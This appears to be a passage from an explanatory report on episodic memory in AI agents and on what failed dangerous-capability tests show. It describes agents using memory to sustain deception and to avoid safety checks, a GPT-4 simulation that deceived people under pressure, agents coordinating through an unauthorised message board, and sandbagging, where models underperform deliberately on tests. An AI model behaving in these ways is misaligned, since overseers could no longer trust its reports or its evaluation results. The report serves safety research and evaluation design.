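DeChant argues that episodic memory, an agent's memory of events it took part in, adds risks. An agent can tell a simple lie without this memory, by denying everything every time. But to keep up a complicated deception over many steps, it has to remember what it did and what it told people. An agent with episodic memory could also remember private information, or learn when and how people carry out safety checks and avoid them. Because an agent's memories depend on what happens to it after release, developers can't know in advance which ones it will use to make plans.

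DeChant's evidence for the first risk is an experiment in which GPT-4 was under pressure to do something illegal in a simulation. It deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. DeChant treats the scratchpad as a crude memory, but it also let the model reason in writing, so the experiment can't show which caused the increase. A test could vary the two separately to find out. Much of the rest of his case draws on research into human memory, which may not apply to language models. The goal-drift study gives some support to his worry that remembered episodes could act like examples in a prompt and override an agent's instructions.

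DeChant also accepts that memory can make agents safer. People can't watch everything an agent does, so they need a record to know what it did and to explain its actions. He points out that an agent's own past may be the easiest information to withhold from it. An agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, but its history exists only where someone has stored it. An operator who controls that store can delete a dangerous episode or add a useful one.

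He therefore proposes that people should be able to understand an agent's memories, add or delete them, and separate them from the rest of the system, but that the agent shouldn't be able to change them. The last rule conflicts with tools, such as Anthropic's, that let agents edit their own files. Agents need to correct outdated notes, so a developer could let the agent edit its working notes but keep a separate log that the agent can't alter.

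His argument also suggests that testers should run some tests with a store that the agent has filled during weeks of ordinary use. A test that always starts with an empty store won't detect whether the agent can learn from past safety checks.

### When a model fails the test

A model that fails a test of a dangerous capability when it has no notes and can't reason in writing may still be dangerous, because often someone can easily supply what was missing. In Mishra and Mishra's office tasks, for example, adding a simple store of facts turned consistent failure into frequent success with very few extra resources. A person who wants to misuse a model can add such a store in an afternoon. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a message board that nobody had authorised, so a developer also can't assume that agents will have only the memory it gives them.

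The tester may also not have found the best way to run the model. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound because they used one simple scaffold. They found that newer models generally reach higher scores with large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may miss more of a model's ability with each generation. This matters particularly for hacking because, The Decoder reports, extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by testing whether an attack on a practice system succeeds.

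Even a well-run test leaves some uncertainty. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a success rate of up to about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 failures in a row, that upper limit falls to about 3%. A low success rate can still be a risk if an attacker can keep trying. At 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 64%.

A model might also fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Ruan and colleagues mention research into whether models underperform on dangerous-capability tests so that developers will release them. Sandbagging doesn't require memory, so taking away a model's notes doesn't prevent it. The model can follow a fixed rule such as "do badly on anything that looks like hacking". Scoring much worse on a harmful task than on its harmless counterpart would be a warning sign, as would scoring far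 below chance on multiple-choice questions. But a model that recognises both tasks as parts of a test could do equally badly on each, so similar scores don't rule out sandbagging.

A failed test supports a limited statement, such as "this model, with this scaffold, no external memory and 10 million tokens per run, failed all 100 attempts at this task". That may be enough to make a decision about a product whose developer can stop users from replacing the scaffold. It is much weaker evidence about a model whose weights anyone can download, because users may add notes, a larger token budget or more training.

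To claim that a lack of memory makes a model safe, the developer would need to show that the harmful goal requires more memory than the agent can get in total. That would take a lower bound on the memory required, like the ones for the T-maze and the 20-digit code, and evidence that the agent has no other place to store information. A success is easier to interpret. If a model completes a dangerous task with almost no memory, anyone who can run it under the same conditions has access to that ability.
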